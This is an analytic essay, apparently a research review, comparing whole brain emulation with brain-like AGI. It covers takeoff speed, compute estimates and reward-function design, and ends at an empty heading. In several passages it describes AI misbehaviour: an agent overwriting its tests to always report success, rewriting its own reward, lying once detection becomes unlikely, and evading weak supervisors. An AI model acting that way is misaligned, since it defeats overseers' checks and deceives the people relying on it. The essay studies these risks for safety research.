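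Researchers still don't know whether slicing and photographing a brain can ever be enough to emulate it. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom thought it could, if combined with laboratory experiments on living neurons. Eth doubted this, because neurons also process information inside their cell bodies and branches, and about 200 less common signalling chemicals affect them. He expected emulation to need nanoscale probes that could record these processes in a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues agree that nobody will record every neuron of a living mammal's brain in the foreseeable future. They propose to learn how structure determines function in worms, flies and fish, and then to infer the function of larger brains from their structure, though no one has shown that this inference works.

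### Fast copies of a mind that is hard to edit

An emulation's structure would be as tangled as that of the brain it came from. Anna Salamon, in a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, compares that structure to spaghetti code. An emulation would face the same difficulty with self-editing that Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect to slow brain-inspired AI. But in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon also lists ways to get more out of an emulation without understanding it. Its owners could copy it and speed it up like any other software. They could save it when it was most productive and restart it from there whenever it tired. They could also try many small biological changes or kinds of education on different copies, then replace all the others with whichever did best. Evolution improved brains by trial and error, which would be much quicker on software.

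Salamon and Shulman's best-known example is a race between two countries. The United States built a nuclear bomb about four years before the next country did. If a country had the same lead in emulation and could run its emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, the researchers would have four thousand years to think before the rival caught up. Salamon offers this as a reason for hope, since the leader could use the time to design careful safety measures for more powerful AI.

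The example depends heavily on the speed-up.

| Speed compared with a person | Thinking time in a four-year lead |
|---|---|
| 1× | 4 years |
| 5× | 20 years |
| 100× | 400 years |
| 1,000× | 4,000 years |

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that present hardware could run a brain emulation at no more than about five times human speed. A detailed model has to update every neuron for each tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all the chips must finish one update before any can start the next. At five times human speed, the chips have 20 microseconds for each update, and the arithmetic alone takes about 11. At a thousand times human speed, they would have only a tenth of a microsecond, but a message from one chip to another and back takes about one microsecond. A thousandfold speed-up would therefore require very different hardware or a much simpler model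 of the neuron.

Faster thinking also would not speed up research by the same amount, because physical experiments would take as long as before. An emulated chemist running at a thousand times human speed would wait almost three subjective years for a reaction that takes a day. Salamon sees an advantage for AI safety in this difference in speed. If emulations supervised the development of a less human AI, its computers would seem slow to them, so they could follow its progress more closely.

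### Hanson and Shulman on a sudden takeoff

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson described how he expected brain emulations to arrive. Investors would stay away while a project with a 1% chance of success cost a trillion dollars, but dozens of groups would try once the cost fell below a billion. When one succeeded, its nearest rival would probably be no more than about a year behind. The first emulation would be too expensive to be useful, so its makers would simplify it step by step, checking each time that it stayed sane. Hanson expected the easy savings to cut the cost by several orders of magnitude and then run out. Companies would sell emulated labour, and the world economy would settle into a new, faster rate of growth.

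Hanson did not expect any one group to take over the world. He thought life had gained an enormous lead over non-life, and humans over other animals, because almost no innovations could pass between them. Farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because others could learn from them, and he expected emulation projects to leak information in the same way.

Shulman thought this overlooked what would happen inside the leading project. Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, considers the moment when running an emulated engineer becomes cheaper than hiring a human one. The project can then copy its best engineer as often as its hardware allows, and the copies can work on making emulations more efficient, which makes room for more copies. He describes the process with three quantities:

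rate of growth of s = h × e(s)

Here s is the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving emulations, h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Efficiency e rises with s because knowledge accumulates.

To illustrate the model with invented figures, suppose a project has already used 10,000 researcher-years and efficiency rises by a fixed percentage each time this total doubles.

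| Emulated researchers at the start | Rise in efficiency per doubling | Time for ten doublings | Efficiency afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 100 years | 1,024 times the original |
| 1,000 | 10% | 4,800 years | 2.6 times |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 37 days | 1,024 times |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 4.8 years | 2.6 times |

Shulman expected something like the third row, because he reasoned that if a few thousand human engineers had been making good progress, millions of copies of the best ones should progress extremely fast. He thought governments would nationalise any project that reached this point and give it a large share of the country's computers. Hanson's remark that the easy gains run out implies that efficiency will soon rise by much less per doubling, as in the fourth row. Neither had data on how much efficiency rises per doubling, and the model can't be used to find it.

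More recent hardware estimates somewhat support Hanson's view. At $2 an hour per H100 chip, an emulation can use about 100 chips before it costs more than an expert paid $200 an hour. The 2026 memo puts the world's stock at the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of the year, enough to run 400,000 such emulations at normal speed, though well short of Shulman's millions. But a government that controlled a tenth of those chips could run 40,000, about 80 times the number of people who work on brain emulation today.

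The two also disagreed about how loyal the copies would be. Shulman imagined a state that scanned only people it trusted, tested their copies exhaustively and regularly restored them from saved versions, so that millions of workers kept the same aims. Hanson replied that companies would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and that such people are rarely fanatics. He also doubted that early copies would hold together as a cartel, since twins quarrel and ideological movements split.

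Yudkowsky questioned a premise that both had accepted. He didn't see how anyone could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without understanding how it worked, and he thought anyone who did understand it could also make it smarter. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably contain far more detail than it needed, so engineers could make it much more efficient just by leaving things out. This is plausible because nobody knows which details matter, but that also means nobody knows how much engineers could leave out.

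Hanson and Shulman disagreed mainly about how concentrated the gains would be. Hanson thought that faster growth might accelerate again within a few years, so he too allowed for a takeoff quick by historical standards. But he expected many companies and countries to go through it together.

How suddenly a takeoff from brain emulation starts may depend on which of the three requirements engineers meet last. If it is computing power, the first emulations will be slow and expensive, and people will have warning. If it is neuroscience, which Salamon thinks more likely, computers may already be cheap when the first emulation works, and its owners could make a great many copies at once. *Superintelligence* lists a slower takeoff among the supposed benefits of emulation, but the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 27* questions whether takeoff would clearly be slower.

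### A person's values in a machine

An emulation would start with a person's values, so its makers would not have to specify any. They could also use psychology and psychiatry to check for antisocial tendencies in candidates before the scan and in the emulation afterwards. No comparable methods exist for an unfamiliar kind of mind. Salamon also suggests designing institutions for emulations in advance, since people already know a lot about what motivates humans.

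Psychologists developed these tests on people in ordinary circumstances, which limits how well they apply to emulations. An emulation might have thousands of copies, no body and control over a country's computers. Someone who was honest as a hospital manager might not stay honest in that position, and no psychologist has studied a person in it.

The copy might also be inaccurate. Eth expects small mistakes to be tolerable because the brain copes well with minor disturbances. The 2026 memo agrees about basic functioning, since patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. But common antidepressants change how people process emotions, and changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore be coherent and still gradually become a different person. It would pass a conversation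 test on its first day, and people relying on it might not notice the change for months.

Even an accurate copy might later change. Eth argues that emulations would avoid changes that would turn them into someone they didn't want to be, but this assumes they have the choice. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, a workshop summary by Wiley (2019), reports a suggestion by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk. He suggested that giving up part of an emulation's humanity might bring some other advantage, and that emulations that were very capable but no longer quite human could themselves set off a takeoff.

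Competition would encourage such changes. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes an economy in which emulations do nearly all the work and employers copy whichever ones earn most. According to Eth, Hanson expects most of these emulations to be smarter, more patient and more focused on work than people are today, and sees some weak evidence that they would be more law-abiding and trustworthy. Those traits would help with safety, but employers would favour them only as long as they were profitable. Eth accepts that selection for profit would probably outweigh any early preference for copying ethical people. Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a further pressure towards groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. *Superintelligence 27* adds that an emulation might be accurate enough to do a job without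 being accurate enough to have the original person's values, and an employer would have little reason to pay for the extra accuracy.

The most direct danger is that the copying works perfectly and gives one person too much power. The neuroscientist Randal Koene raised this at the workshop Wiley describes, giving the example of a single bad actor who becomes something like a god. The saved copies that keep an emulation's goals stable would also let a dictator restart any emulation that began to have doubts. Salamon thinks moral objections to treating what may be a conscious person this way might prevent people from using the method at all.

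### Bostrom's ranking and the second transition

Bostrom compares three routes to AGI: emulation, brain-inspired AI, and AI that programmers build from scratch. He considers brain-inspired AI the most dangerous, for two reasons. It would be messier than AI built from scratch, so it would be harder to give it any particular set of values. It would also lack the compassion and other human values that an emulation gets from the original person. The second reason assumes that the builders would copy the brain's intelligence but not whatever makes people care about one another. They might copy both, but their financial incentive would be to copy the intelligence.

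Eth reads Bostrom as undecided at first between emulation and AI built from scratch, and later leaning towards AI built from scratch. Bostrom's reason is that the human brain limits what an emulation can become, while AI built from scratch has no such limit. People will therefore have to go through the arrival of the more powerful kind sooner or later, and if emulation comes first, they face two dangerous transitions instead of one.

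With made-up risks, the argument becomes a simple comparison. Suppose that going straight to AI built from scratch carries a 30% chance of catastrophe, and the transition to emulations carries 10%. The total risk of putting emulation first is

total risk = 1 − (1 − 0.10) × (1 − risk of the second transition)

If emulations don't make the second transition safer, the total risk is 37%. If they halve the second transition's risk from 30% to 15%, the total is 23.5%. The two routes are equally risky if emulations lower the second transition's risk to about 22%, so they would have to remove at least a quarter of that risk to be worth the extra step.

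*Superintelligence 27* lists reasons why emulations might make the later transition to a new kind of AI safer. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so the new AI would be less of a jump. The gap in ability between the AI and its supervisors would be smaller. The group that was ahead in emulation might also have a longer lead, and could develop the new AI with less pressure from rivals. Bostrom concludes that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that the total risk over both transitions is unclear.

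### Eth's J-shaped curve

Eth agrees with Bostrom that brain-inspired AI ranks lowest, but puts emulation above AI built from scratch. He graphs expected safety against similarity to the human brain and describes two effects. The first lowers safety steadily as similarity increases, because a more brain-like system is messier and harder to align with values its builders choose. The second raises safety, but only when the system resembles a particular brain so closely that it contains that person's values. Together, the effects produce a J-shaped curve, with AI built from scratch at a moderate height, brain-inspired AI at the bottom and emulation at the top.

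Eth gives no numbers, but a made-up formula produces the same shape. Let x be similarity to the brain, from 0 to 1, and let

safety = (6 − 4x) + 6x⁸

The part in brackets is how easily people can choose the system's values, and the last term is the benefit of values it inherits.

| Similarity x | Ease of choosing values | Inherited values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (built from scratch) | 6.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
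| 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.75 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| 1 (emulation) | 2.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

Because x is raised to a high power, human values appear only when the copy is nearly complete. If they appeared more gradually, with x² in place of x⁸, a system at 0.75 would score 6.4 and be safer than one built from scratch. Eth's curve therefore depends on how much of a brain one has to copy before the copy has human values. Neuroscientists have not established this, and there may be no single answer, because "similarity" combines mechanisms and values, which can vary separately.

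The left end of the curve is also less certain than it was in 2017. Eth's category of AI built from scratch includes machine learning as well as clean reasoners, and the large networks companies have built since then are as hard to interpret as anything modelled on the brain. If that makes them equally hard to align, the downward slope mostly disappears.

Eth gives several reasons for putting emulation first despite the second transition. The first emulation would be about as intelligent as a person, and no one among seven billion people had managed to take over the world, whereas the first AI built from scratch might be far more intelligent than anyone. The brain's messy structure would probably also slow an emulation's self-improvement, giving people time to stop a dangerous one. But none of those seven billion people could make a million loyal copies of themselves, which weakens the comparison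 between them and an emulation.

His main reason is that emulations could help with the harder transition. Society could copy unusually able and ethical people, and the copies would have more time to think about how to build the next kind of AI safely. Such a team would be more likely to succeed than ordinary people. Emulations could also supply training data. An AI that learns human values from people's reactions can collect only so many in a day, and Eth expected emulations running a thousand times faster to provide far more.

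Salamon reports in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that, in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, the vast majority of participants also thought emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer. They had no emulations to base this opinion on.

### Getting brain-inspired AI by accident

Even someone who agrees with Eth about safety might not want to fund emulation research. Salamon says this research needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, all of which would also help people build brain-inspired AI. Bostrom therefore argues that it could be wiser to promote AI built from scratch, even if emulation would be safer, because a push towards emulation might first produce brain-inspired AI, which he considers the most dangerous design.

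With the invented risks from the last comparison, a successful emulation-first route carries a 23.5% chance of catastrophe. Suppose brain-inspired AI carries a 50% chance. Aiming for emulation is then riskier than going straight to AI built from scratch if the programme has more than about a one-in-four chance of ending in brain-inspired AI.

Sandberg and Koene are less worried. At the 2019 workshop, they concluded that work on emulation might not help AI research much, because a team can copy how neurons work at a low level without learning how the whole brain reasons. Their argument is more convincing for some parts of the work than for others. A rule that predicts how a neuron fires from its shape and proteins would help an emulation but explain little about thought. To learn, however, an emulation would also need a rule for how synapses change, which is much closer to what a designer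 of brain-inspired AI would want.

Eth proposes speeding up work on nanoscale probes, which he thinks would help emulation most. He admits that the probes would also help brain-inspired AI, but he expects the two brain-based designs to arrive close together, so a small difference in how much the probes help each one could decide which comes first. If brain-inspired AI were due in 2060 and emulation in 2063, probes that brought the first forward by four years and the second by eight would make emulation arrive a year earlier than brain-inspired AI. AI built from scratch might come decades before or after both, so a shift of a few years would be less likely to change its place in the order. The reasoning is sound if the two brain-based designs are due that close together, which is a guess.

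*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research before AGI would bring AGI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience contributes so little to current AI progress. The same spending would bring emulation forward by only about nine days, because AI would soon redo most of the work. If these figures are right, both the coupling problem and the benefit of the research are small. But the estimates are rough, and they would be badly wrong if neuroscientists discovered a learning method that AI companies lacked.

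### Whether emulation could still come first

The evidence is much better on what emulation would require than on how emulations would behave. Researchers have measured how much of each brain they have mapped and what the mapping cost, and drug studies show how easily changes in brain chemistry alter a person. Nobody has emulated even a worm, so claims about which people society would copy, whether the copies would stay loyal and how well they would supervise other AIs are judgements.

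The evidence on progress also makes it unlikely that human emulation will arrive before AGI, as Eth hoped. The 2026 memo expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, while a human emulation is decades away at the present pace. Superintelligent AI could shorten that wait, but someone would still have to work out the rules, test them on a mouse and scan a human brain, mostly in that order. The memo estimates that this work would take six months if almost everything goes right and more than a year if it doesn't. By then, other AI systems would do the same intellectual work for a tiny fraction of the price.

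An emulation could still be useful for a task that needed a particular person, or if governments halted AI development until emulations were ready. The memo gives about a 1% chance that emulations would help and countries would agree to such a halt. That figure is a guess about politics, and it would rise if governments became frightened enough of existing AI systems.

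## A learning agent built on the brain's algorithm

An emulation needs a scan of a particular person's brain, but researchers might build AGI from the brain's learning method alone. Byrnes, a physicist by training who works at the research organisation Astera, expects them to. He thinks language models will stop short of superintelligence and that a design he calls brain-like AGI will replace them. It would start without any person's memories and learn as people do. He expects it to go from obscurity to superintelligence in two years at most, and not to care whether people live or die unless someone invents a way to make it care.

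### The parts of the agent

*Foom & Doom 2* (2025) classifies brain-like AGI as a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards rather than by copying examples. The agent has four main parts.

| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts what will happen, including the results of possible actions | People who join that queue get ice cream |
| Planner | Proposes courses of action and chooses one | Join the queue or walk on |
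| Value function | Estimates how much reward a situation will lead to | Standing in the queue is worth 9 |
| Reward function | Scores what actually happens | Eating ice cream when hungry scores 10 |

Programmers write the reward function, and the agent learns the rest from experience. Byrnes thinks that in people the hypothalamus and brainstem supply most of the reward function, and that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is the main source of intelligence.

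A standard rule for learning values compares each estimate with what happens next:

new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × value of next situation − old value)

Here α sets how far each experience moves the estimate, and γ discounts rewards that come later. Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the agent visits an ice-cream van several times.

| Visits so far | Value of queueing | Value of holding an ice cream |
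|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Many | 9 | 10 |

Only eating the ice cream produces a reward, but with practice the agent gradually comes to value the queue too. An agent with a good world model can skip most of this practice. If it already values ice cream and predicts that queueing will get it some, it can join the queue the first time it sees one. People use the same ability on a larger scale when they carry out a plan nobody has tried before, such as landing on the moon.

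The agent would keep learning as it worked. Byrnes points out that a person practising with an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot improves within hours, without a research project to adapt the human brain to it. He expects a single AGI design to learn robotics, industrial design or any other job in the same way.

### The cortex as an existence proof

Byrnes's main evidence that such a design is possible is the human brain, which already uses one. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers, and he thinks it runs more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random connections. Readers who doubt this can apply his argument to the whole brain instead. The instructions for building the brain fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet people with the same brain design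 later invented farming, science and computers, which had no obvious connection with life on the savannah.

He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. Nobody knows how this core works. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about the layers of the cortex, and the simulations based on them are toys. A simulation based on a correct and complete theory could do what the cortex does.

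The argument shows that a powerful learning method exists, but not how much of human achievement comes from it. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, the engineer Jacob Cannell (2023) describes the human brain as a standard primate brain, somewhat enlarged and trained for longer. He thinks that people without culture would be little smarter than apes, and that language made the difference by letting knowledge build up over generations.

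Byrnes accepts that knowledge builds up, but asks what kind of mind can keep adding to it. In a discussion of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he imagines sealing millions of AIs in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans started in much the same position and developed science and industry. He thinks today's language models would fail to do the same because they can't reliably decide which new ideas to keep permanently, so their errors would accumulate. Nobody has run the experiment at close to that scale.

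### Could one graphics card be enough?

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. He assumed that engineers would first spend a few years making the software efficient. His estimate starts from the brain:

10¹⁴ signals through synapses per second × 1 calculation per signal = 10¹⁴ calculations per second

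The card can do about 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second. Byrnes chose low figures from the ranges in a report by Joe Carlsmith. The report's highest figures, 10¹⁵ signals per second and 100 calculations per signal, would require more than a thousand such cards.

Byrnes nevertheless considers 10¹⁴ generous, because engineers would write the brain's method directly for computer chips instead of simulating neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers in an instant, but would take far longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Byrnes thinks writing the method directly might reduce the requirement by a factor of about 100, though he says he is not justifying that number.

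The training claim depends heavily on that factor. *Foom & Doom 1* suggests that one consumer card could also train the AGI from scratch, using a thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. A brain doing 10¹⁴ calculations a second for 20 years does about 6 × 10²² in total, which is three times the suggested amount and would take the card 24 years. A hundredfold reduction would cut this to three months. In practice, Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks.

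In a comment on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, a reader objects that the card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies full grids of numbers. Most of the brain's synapses are silent at any moment, and graphics cards handle such scattered activity badly. Cannell estimates that a high-end chip can fetch only about 10¹² numbers from memory per second, a hundredth of what the brain's activity would require. Byrnes's hundredfold saving would then only make up for this shortfall, so a single card would learn at about human speed.

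Much of his forecast would still hold if training took a thousand times as much hardware as he expects, because the large AI companies could easily supply the 10,000 H100s required. Such an error would matter more for regulation. By his estimate, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once they knew the method, so governments could not prevent it by monitoring large data centres.

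### Why takeoff would not need self-improvement

Byrnes's estimate of zero to 30 person-years of research covers only the work after the new design first does something impressive that points towards AGI. He thinks most of the work comes before that. A language model gains many human abilities early by imitating text, but it is then unclear how to take it far beyond what people know. A brain-like agent has to build its own understanding, so he argues that any obstacle that could keep it below superintelligence would already have kept it from doing intellectual work that language models can't.

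Byrnes compares brain-like AGI to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Getting such a program to a skilled player's level took a lot of work, but making it far better than any person took little more. A brain-like AGI could likewise improve by having more neurons, running faster or merging what many copies had learned. He thinks a single training run might take it from irrelevance to superintelligence, perhaps within a week.

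None of this requires the AI to do research on itself. Byrnes thinks an AI's ability to do excellent AI research would come from a general competence that extended to every other field, so the decisive jump would already have happened. Self-improvement would only shorten the remaining work. For example, if 15 researchers would need two years to finish the work, but their AI took over after 18 months and did the rest in a week, takeoff would last about a year and a half instead of two years.

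He also expects almost nobody to use the system before it becomes superintelligent, since its engineers could do more by improving it than by selling it. So there would be no economic warning of the kind that Christiano's test measures. A group that was well ahead and kept its method secret could slow down to run safety tests, but Byrnes thinks this would gain months at best. In 2025 he guessed that the new design was 5 to 25 years away.

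The AlphaZero analogy supports part of this. A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* noted that a related program, AlphaGo Zero, rose from a rating of about 2,400 to 4,000 between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run. The lower rating is roughly that of the thousandth-best human player, and the higher one is above the best. By the standard rating formula, a 1,600-point lead gives an expected score of

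1 / (1 + 10^(−1600/400)) = 0.9999

or 9,999 points from 10,000 games. But the reader also estimated that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation if developers choose the best program size at each stage. Go programs as a whole also took many years to pass through the human range.

Cannell adds that Go is an extremely simple world. A small network can master it by playing far more games than anyone could in a lifetime, but the real world needs a much larger model. An agent learning to run a company would also have to wait for customers to respond. AlphaZero is good evidence that learning can continue past human level, but weaker evidence about how quickly an agent would pass that level in other fields.

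### Would people see weaker versions first?

Christiano and others doubt that companies spending billions of dollars to find a cheap and powerful method could keep missing it. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare where so much money can be made, but he gives a few examples of ideas that arrived later than they might have, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin.

Readers of *Foom & Doom 1* made a stronger version of the objection. Evolution improves a brain in small steps, so each component must have been useful when it appeared. If the cortex depends on 20 separate innovations, researchers might find a few of them and build a weak or very expensive AGI, then spend years finding the others. They could also combine an early version with a language model. One reader expected someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big computer cluster more than a year before anyone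 could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

Byrnes replied that early versions might work without impressing anyone, because to impress people they would have to do something that language models could not. This argument has become stronger as language models have improved, since a new design must now be more advanced to stand out. But the same progress makes the jump less dramatic, because the world would already have very capable AI.

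He also can't think of an obstacle that would make takeoff slow. It would have to let the new design look like a path to AGI but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. If researchers did get stuck, they could look for the missing tricks in 100,000 existing papers on the brain.

The reader who expected the big cluster suggested that inefficiency would be the obstacle. An early version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a brain. If researchers halved the requirement every six months, they would take five years to close the gap. Byrnes expects them to do most of this work while the design is still obscure, because nobody wants to wait a year for a training run when a few months of programming could make it much faster. This is plausible for a small laboratory, but a company with huge data centres could run the inefficient version immediately. The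 world would then see AGI while it was still expensive to run.

Other critics think there may be no major secret left to find. One reader cited the researcher Beren Millidge, who believes machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. Another sign is that several quite different network designs perform about as well as the transformer, the standard design for language models. Cannell argues that evolution found similar solutions in several distant lineages and that engineers have now rediscovered them. Byrnes replies that machine learning is a very broad category and that older network designs gained much less from extra computation than transformers do.

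Cannell estimated that training GPT-4 took about as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, and far more data, yet the model captured only some of human intelligence. That could mean the brain has a better algorithm, as Byrnes believes, or that neural networks needed somewhat more computation and some refinement, as Cannell concluded. Language models have improved rapidly since then, which favours Cannell's reading, although they still learn from far more text than anyone could read.

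### Is the brain already near its limits?

Cannell's main objection to a sudden takeoff is that the brain is already efficient. He judges efficiency against a Pareto frontier, the set of designs in which engineers can improve one quality only by giving up another. A brain can be far from the limits set by physics and still be close to the best practical design, just as a car can be well designed and still be far slower than light.

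Yudkowsky argued that the brain uses about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy for its calculations. By Cannell's figures, a brain does 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on about 10 watts, or 10⁻¹³ joules each. A millionfold improvement would leave 10⁻¹⁹ joules per operation, or about 0.6 electronvolts. Cannell thinks no reliable conventional computer could read a number from memory, do a calculation and store the result with so little energy. Exotic reversible computers might, but he expects them to be bulky, slow or fragile.

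Cannell also estimated how fast an AI could retrain itself. He thought a human-level system would need 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ calculations, and assumed that each further level would need ten times more. In 2023 the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, compared with the brain-emulation memo's 40 million for the end of 2026. Taking Cannell's upper figure and 10¹⁵ calculations a second per chip gives these training times:

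| Level | Every chip in 2023 | Every chip in late 2026 | 1% of chips in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.2 days | 42 minutes | 2.9 days |
| One level above | 12 days | 7 hours | 29 days |
| Two levels above | 116 days | 2.9 days | 290 days |

Hardware is therefore a much weaker brake than it was when Cannell wrote, though it could still slow a single project considerably.

Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from making a brain-like AGI larger and faster and running many copies, which doesn't require it to be more energy-efficient than the brain. He thinks engineers might save a factor of about two by leaving out functions such as smell, but he does not count on beating the brain by orders of magnitude. Even his one-card AGI would use more power than a brain, since an RTX 4090 draws about 450 watts, 45 times what Cannell allows for a brain. A company could run larger systems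 by buying more electricity.

Cannell's objection is therefore stronger against Yudkowsky's account than against Byrnes's. He disagrees with Byrnes mainly about software. Cannell estimates that training a human-level system takes 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as Byrnes allows, and he thinks a new algorithm is unlikely to close a gap that large suddenly.

### The Riemann example

Byrnes's best-known example of a long-hidden solution is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In 2025 he pointed out that the hypothesis remained unproved despite a $1 million prize, and that the proof might still turn out to be elegant. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's Claude model after about six weeks of work, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

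The proof supports Byrnes's narrow point, since a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years was solved in weeks. It does not yet support his suggestion that hidden solutions may be simple. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines of code long, though thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge as expecting the argument to become far simpler. Even then, a proof about prime numbers would not be evidence that intelligence has a simple core.

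The result does count against another of Byrnes's predictions, that language models would remain research aids, comparable to search engines, while people made the discoveries. Alpöge wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end. A language model might therefore help find the cortex's learning method sooner than Byrnes expected. But software can check every step of a proof, while researchers have to train a system to find out whether a new learning method works. Byrnes had already said he wasn't sure it mattered who found the method, because his main concern is what happens afterwards.

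### Learning about people without caring about them

Suppose a brain-like agent watches Ahmed join the queue for ice cream. It learns that Ahmed wants ice cream, that the queue leads to it and that nobody objects. These facts improve its world model, but they don't make it want to queue unless it already values ice cream. If it watches people being kind, it will learn what kindness looks like and how others respond to it. It could use that knowledge to help people or to deceive them. Hunters and soldiers also think about what their targets know and want.

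People often pick up desires by watching others, and Byrnes thinks this happens because the brain rewards them for fitting in. Someone may want to try skateboarding after seeing a friend take it up, but may be put off it if they despise the skateboarder. A language model copies human behaviour more directly, because it learns to predict the next word and then produces it. Byrnes therefore thinks friendly behaviour is some evidence of good character in a language model, but almost none in a brain-like AGI without social drives.

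Byrnes expects such an agent to be ruthless because its planner searches for the actions that lead to the most value. If it wants a person to be happy, it may consider forcibly drugging them. Cooperation would often serve its interests, and people might then assume it would also cooperate when it had nothing to gain. He thinks this assumption comes from experience with other people, nearly all of whom have social drives.

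### A reward function written in code

Programmers would have to write the reward function for a brain-like AGI, and Byrnes says nobody knows what that code should be. A program learns from what its code actually rewards, even if the programmers meant to reward something else. One game-playing program paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. An agent rewarded for writing software that passes its tests could replace the tests with a line that always reports success.

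Even a well-chosen reward function doesn't fully control the agent, because the planner chooses actions using the learned value function, and the reward arrives only afterwards. For most actions this causes little trouble, since experience soon corrects a wrong estimate. But if the agent wrongly estimates that rewriting its own reward function would be good, it may do so before experience corrects the estimate.

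Programmers might instead train a network to recognise behaviour that people approve of, and use its ratings as the reward. Companies do something similar when they refine language models. Byrnes thinks it works there because the refinement only slightly changes a model that is already capable. A brain-like agent would learn all its behaviour from the reward, so it would have to optimise much harder and would find behaviour that the network mistakenly rates highly.

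A judge can also punish only the misconduct it detects. Suppose a lie gains the agent 5 points and costs it 100 if the judge notices:

expected gain from lying = 5 − (chance of detection × 100)

If the chance of detection is 10%, lying loses 5 points on average and the agent tells the truth. If it becomes skilled enough to cut that chance to 1%, lying gains 4 points on average and the agent lies. Its goal is the same in both cases, and observers could not have predicted the change from its honest record.

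Byrnes doubts that people could solve this by having weaker AIs supervise stronger ones. Suppose an agent has spent six months building a company and learning about its market. A supervisor that checked only one decision in a thousand would still have to learn most of what the agent had learned to judge that decision, and it might also pick up the ideas that had led the agent astray.

### Borrowing human social drives

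People are sometimes kind, so at least one reward function can produce kindness. Byrnes guesses that the relevant part of the human reward function amounts to dozens or hundreds of lines of code. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, the 2026 revision of his introductory series, makes designing reward functions a research priority. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he suggests adapting two human drives.

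Byrnes calls the first Sympathy Reward, which makes a person feel good when they think a friend is happy and bad when they think the friend is suffering. The second, Approval Reward, applies when the other person is thinking about them, and makes it pleasant to be liked or admired. He would leave out the corresponding drives towards enemies, which make people enjoy a rival's suffering or pick fights.

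A powerful agent motivated by sympathy alone might maximise pleasure by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. Approval Reward works against this in people, who absorb the standards of those they admire and come to take pride in meeting them, even when nobody is watching. An agent that took pride in respecting people's wishes would have a reason not to drug them.

To install these drives, programmers would first have to find the agent's concepts of human emotions. Byrnes leans towards letting it watch many videos of people and then searching its network for those concepts. Detectors for faces and speech would help direct its attention to people, and the reward function would respond when it thought about their feelings. Programmers could choose whose approval it wanted. Nobody has built such a system, and Byrnes says researchers still lack a full account of how human emotions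 work.

An agent that wants approval might also learn only to seem good. Byrnes illustrates this with Bob, who becomes a wine expert. Bob might do so because his friends admire wine experts, or he might love wine first, come to admire people who know about it, and then take pride in being like them. An agent that followed the first route to honesty would probably learn to appear honest, since appearances win approval. Byrnes prefers the second route. He would give the agent a strong dislike of confusion, hoping it would come to admire clear thinkers and take pride in finding and sharing the truth.

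Byrnes calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It would have read-only access to books and websites, work out how to protect the world from dangerous AI, and tell people what it found, whether or not they liked it. He admits the mechanism is convoluted. He expects the plan to fail but thinks the alternatives are worse.

### How the drives could fail

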